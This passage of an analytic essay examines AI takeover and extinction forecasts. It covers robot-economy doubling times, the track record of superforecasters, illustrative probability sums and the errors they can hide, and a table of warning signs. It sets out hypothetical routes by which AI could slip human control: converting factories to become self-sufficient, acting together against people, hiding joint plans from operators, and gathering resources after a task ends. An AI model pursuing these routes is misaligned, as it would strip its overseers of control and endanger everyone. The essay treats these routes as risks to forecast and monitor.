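### From a data centre to a robot economy

Even if superhuman AI researchers arrived in 2027, the date for self-sufficient AI would depend on how fast they could build machines. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the ability to act in the physical world would become the main limit, and that superintelligent systems could overcome it in months. In his scenario, they would buy or convert car factories, hire millions of people, and coach unskilled workers through each step by phone. The first robots would then build more factories. He argued that a robot economy might in principle double every few weeks, since grass can double at that rate.

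Going from about 50,000 humanoid robots to 100 million requires 11 doublings. That would take roughly a decade at the recent pace of about one doubling a year, less than three years at one a quarter, and 11 months at one a month. Kokotajlo and Lee therefore disagree mostly about the doubling time.

The comparison with grass shows that physics allows very fast growth, but not that anyone could soon design machines that achieve it. Car factories are a better argument, because the world already makes tens of millions of vehicles a year and American carmakers switched to making weapons during the Second World War. But they did so on government orders, with a huge workforce that knew what it was making. A similar conversion to making robots would be impossible to hide, but people might welcome it because it would look like an economic boom.

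### How older forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts tried to change each other's minds. Afterwards the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

The same people greatly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did it in July 2025. This error is a good reason to distrust the tournament's dates for capable AI, but a much weaker reason to raise its extinction estimates, because forecasters who misjudged the pace of progress could still be right that machines won't try to kill anyone.

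Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. In a survey about 2025, respondents expected a year-end score of 88% on the software-bug test, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, however, expecting about half of what the companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that overshooting on benchmarks shouldn't change the views of forecasters as a whole by much. Kokotajlo's own record is unusually good. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says his 2021 blog post got most of the next few years right, though he expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and it did so in 2022.

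### An illustration for deliberate extinction

Nobody has a track record of forecasting machine revolts, so any estimate has to combine the probabilities of separate conditions. For example, suppose that AI could deliberately cause human extinction within twenty years only if it were self-sufficient, and that if such AI existed, there would be a 0.2 chance that it would both want to kill everyone and manage to do so in that time.

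- **With Cotra's forecast:** she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, so its chance within twenty is also above 0.5. Multiplying by 0.2 gives more than 10%.
- **With Lee's forecast:** he puts the chance within twenty years below 0.1. Multiplying by 0.2 gives less than 2%.

The 0.2 is an assumption. At 0.02 the results would be more than 1% and less than 0.2%, and at 0.6 they would be more than 30% and less than 6%. Disagreement about AI systems' goals can therefore change the answer even more than disagreement about robots. The same figure also probably does not suit both forecasts. If Lee is right, researchers will probably have decades to make AI systems safe before any could do without people, which should lower the figure.

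Hubinger's ten-year estimate fits Cotra's forecast. It fits Lee's only if everyone could die in a way that didn't require AI systems to survive afterward. Cotra gave her forecast before METR's November report. She has since written that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, so she may now expect self-sufficiency sooner.

The calculation doesn't cover loss of control short of extinction. AI systems that ruled through threats, or a general with an obedient robot army, could end human self-government while leaving everyone alive. Neither would need to wait for self-sufficient AI.

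### How such sums go wrong

Treating linked conditions as independent can make the estimated chance of meeting them all far too low. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI improves extremely fast over the next twenty years. If it does, AI systems have an 80% chance of being able to act together against people and a 60% chance of becoming self-sufficient. If it doesn't, those chances are 20% and 2%. Overall, AI systems then have a 38% chance of being able to act together and about a 19% chance of becoming self-sufficient. Multiplying these gives 7%, but the chance of both is about 15%, assuming for simplicity that the two are independent within each case.

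A calculation can also leave out routes to disaster, as Carlsmith warned about his six premises. The illustration above leaves out a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, and AI systems that cause extinction without a plan to survive it themselves. Each omission makes the total too low as an estimate of the overall extinction risk, though people who add routes have to avoid counting the same disaster twice.

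Public warnings are poor evidence of timing. Within a few weeks of November 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 after all, and Christiano spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. These warnings and Cotra's come from well-informed people but aren't independent, because all three were reacting at least partly to METR's report. Mother Jones points out that Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. It adds that forecasting the overthrow of a government by May is an outlier even among people who fear AI, most of whom expect such extreme risks in a few years.

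Earlier predictions of imminent breakthroughs have often been wrong. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that in 2025 an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the first prediction as mostly false and the second as false. Yet by November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, with Claude's help. If the proof is correct, the second forecaster was right about where AI was heading, despite getting the company and the year wrong.

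Waiting will not quickly settle how soon an uprising could happen. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of a takeover in the next year and another gives 0.1%, and we think each is equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a takeover, we should still give the first person about a 47% chance of being right, because both thought a takeover that year was unlikely. Forecasts about the steps leading to a takeover are much easier to test. If no company has anything like a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, Lifland and colleagues' forecast will have been wrong.

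### Signs to watch

| Condition | Would bring the date nearer | Would push it back |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems finish months-long research projects inside companies without human help | The length of real task that they can complete stops growing |
| Motive | Agents keep gathering access or money after their task has ended, whatever name or role they have | More capable agents keep accepting shutdown in tests that they can't tell from ordinary work |
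| Acting together | Agents from different companies hide joint plans from their operators | Agents reliably report each other when a tester plants a harmful plan among them |
| Doing without people | Robots build and repair most other robots, and AI needs far fewer human workers | Factories keep buying machines that people have to load and mend |

Companies could start testing now whether agents alert people. The baseline is zero, since none of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July alerted a person. Capability is also fairly easy to track if more companies publish records of real work, as OpenAI has. Motive is the hardest to judge, because an agent that behaves well may have good aims or may lack an opportunity to behave badly. Cotra suggests watching for agents that try to obtain their own computers, power supply or robots, because an AI system that tried to take over before it could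 survive alone would need to become less dependent on people.

It may be hard to tell when the last condition has been met. Planned Obsolescence predicts a period in which AI systems do most of the research, robots are common and people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain. During that time nobody would be sure whether the machines could manage without those people, and testing this would be very risky.
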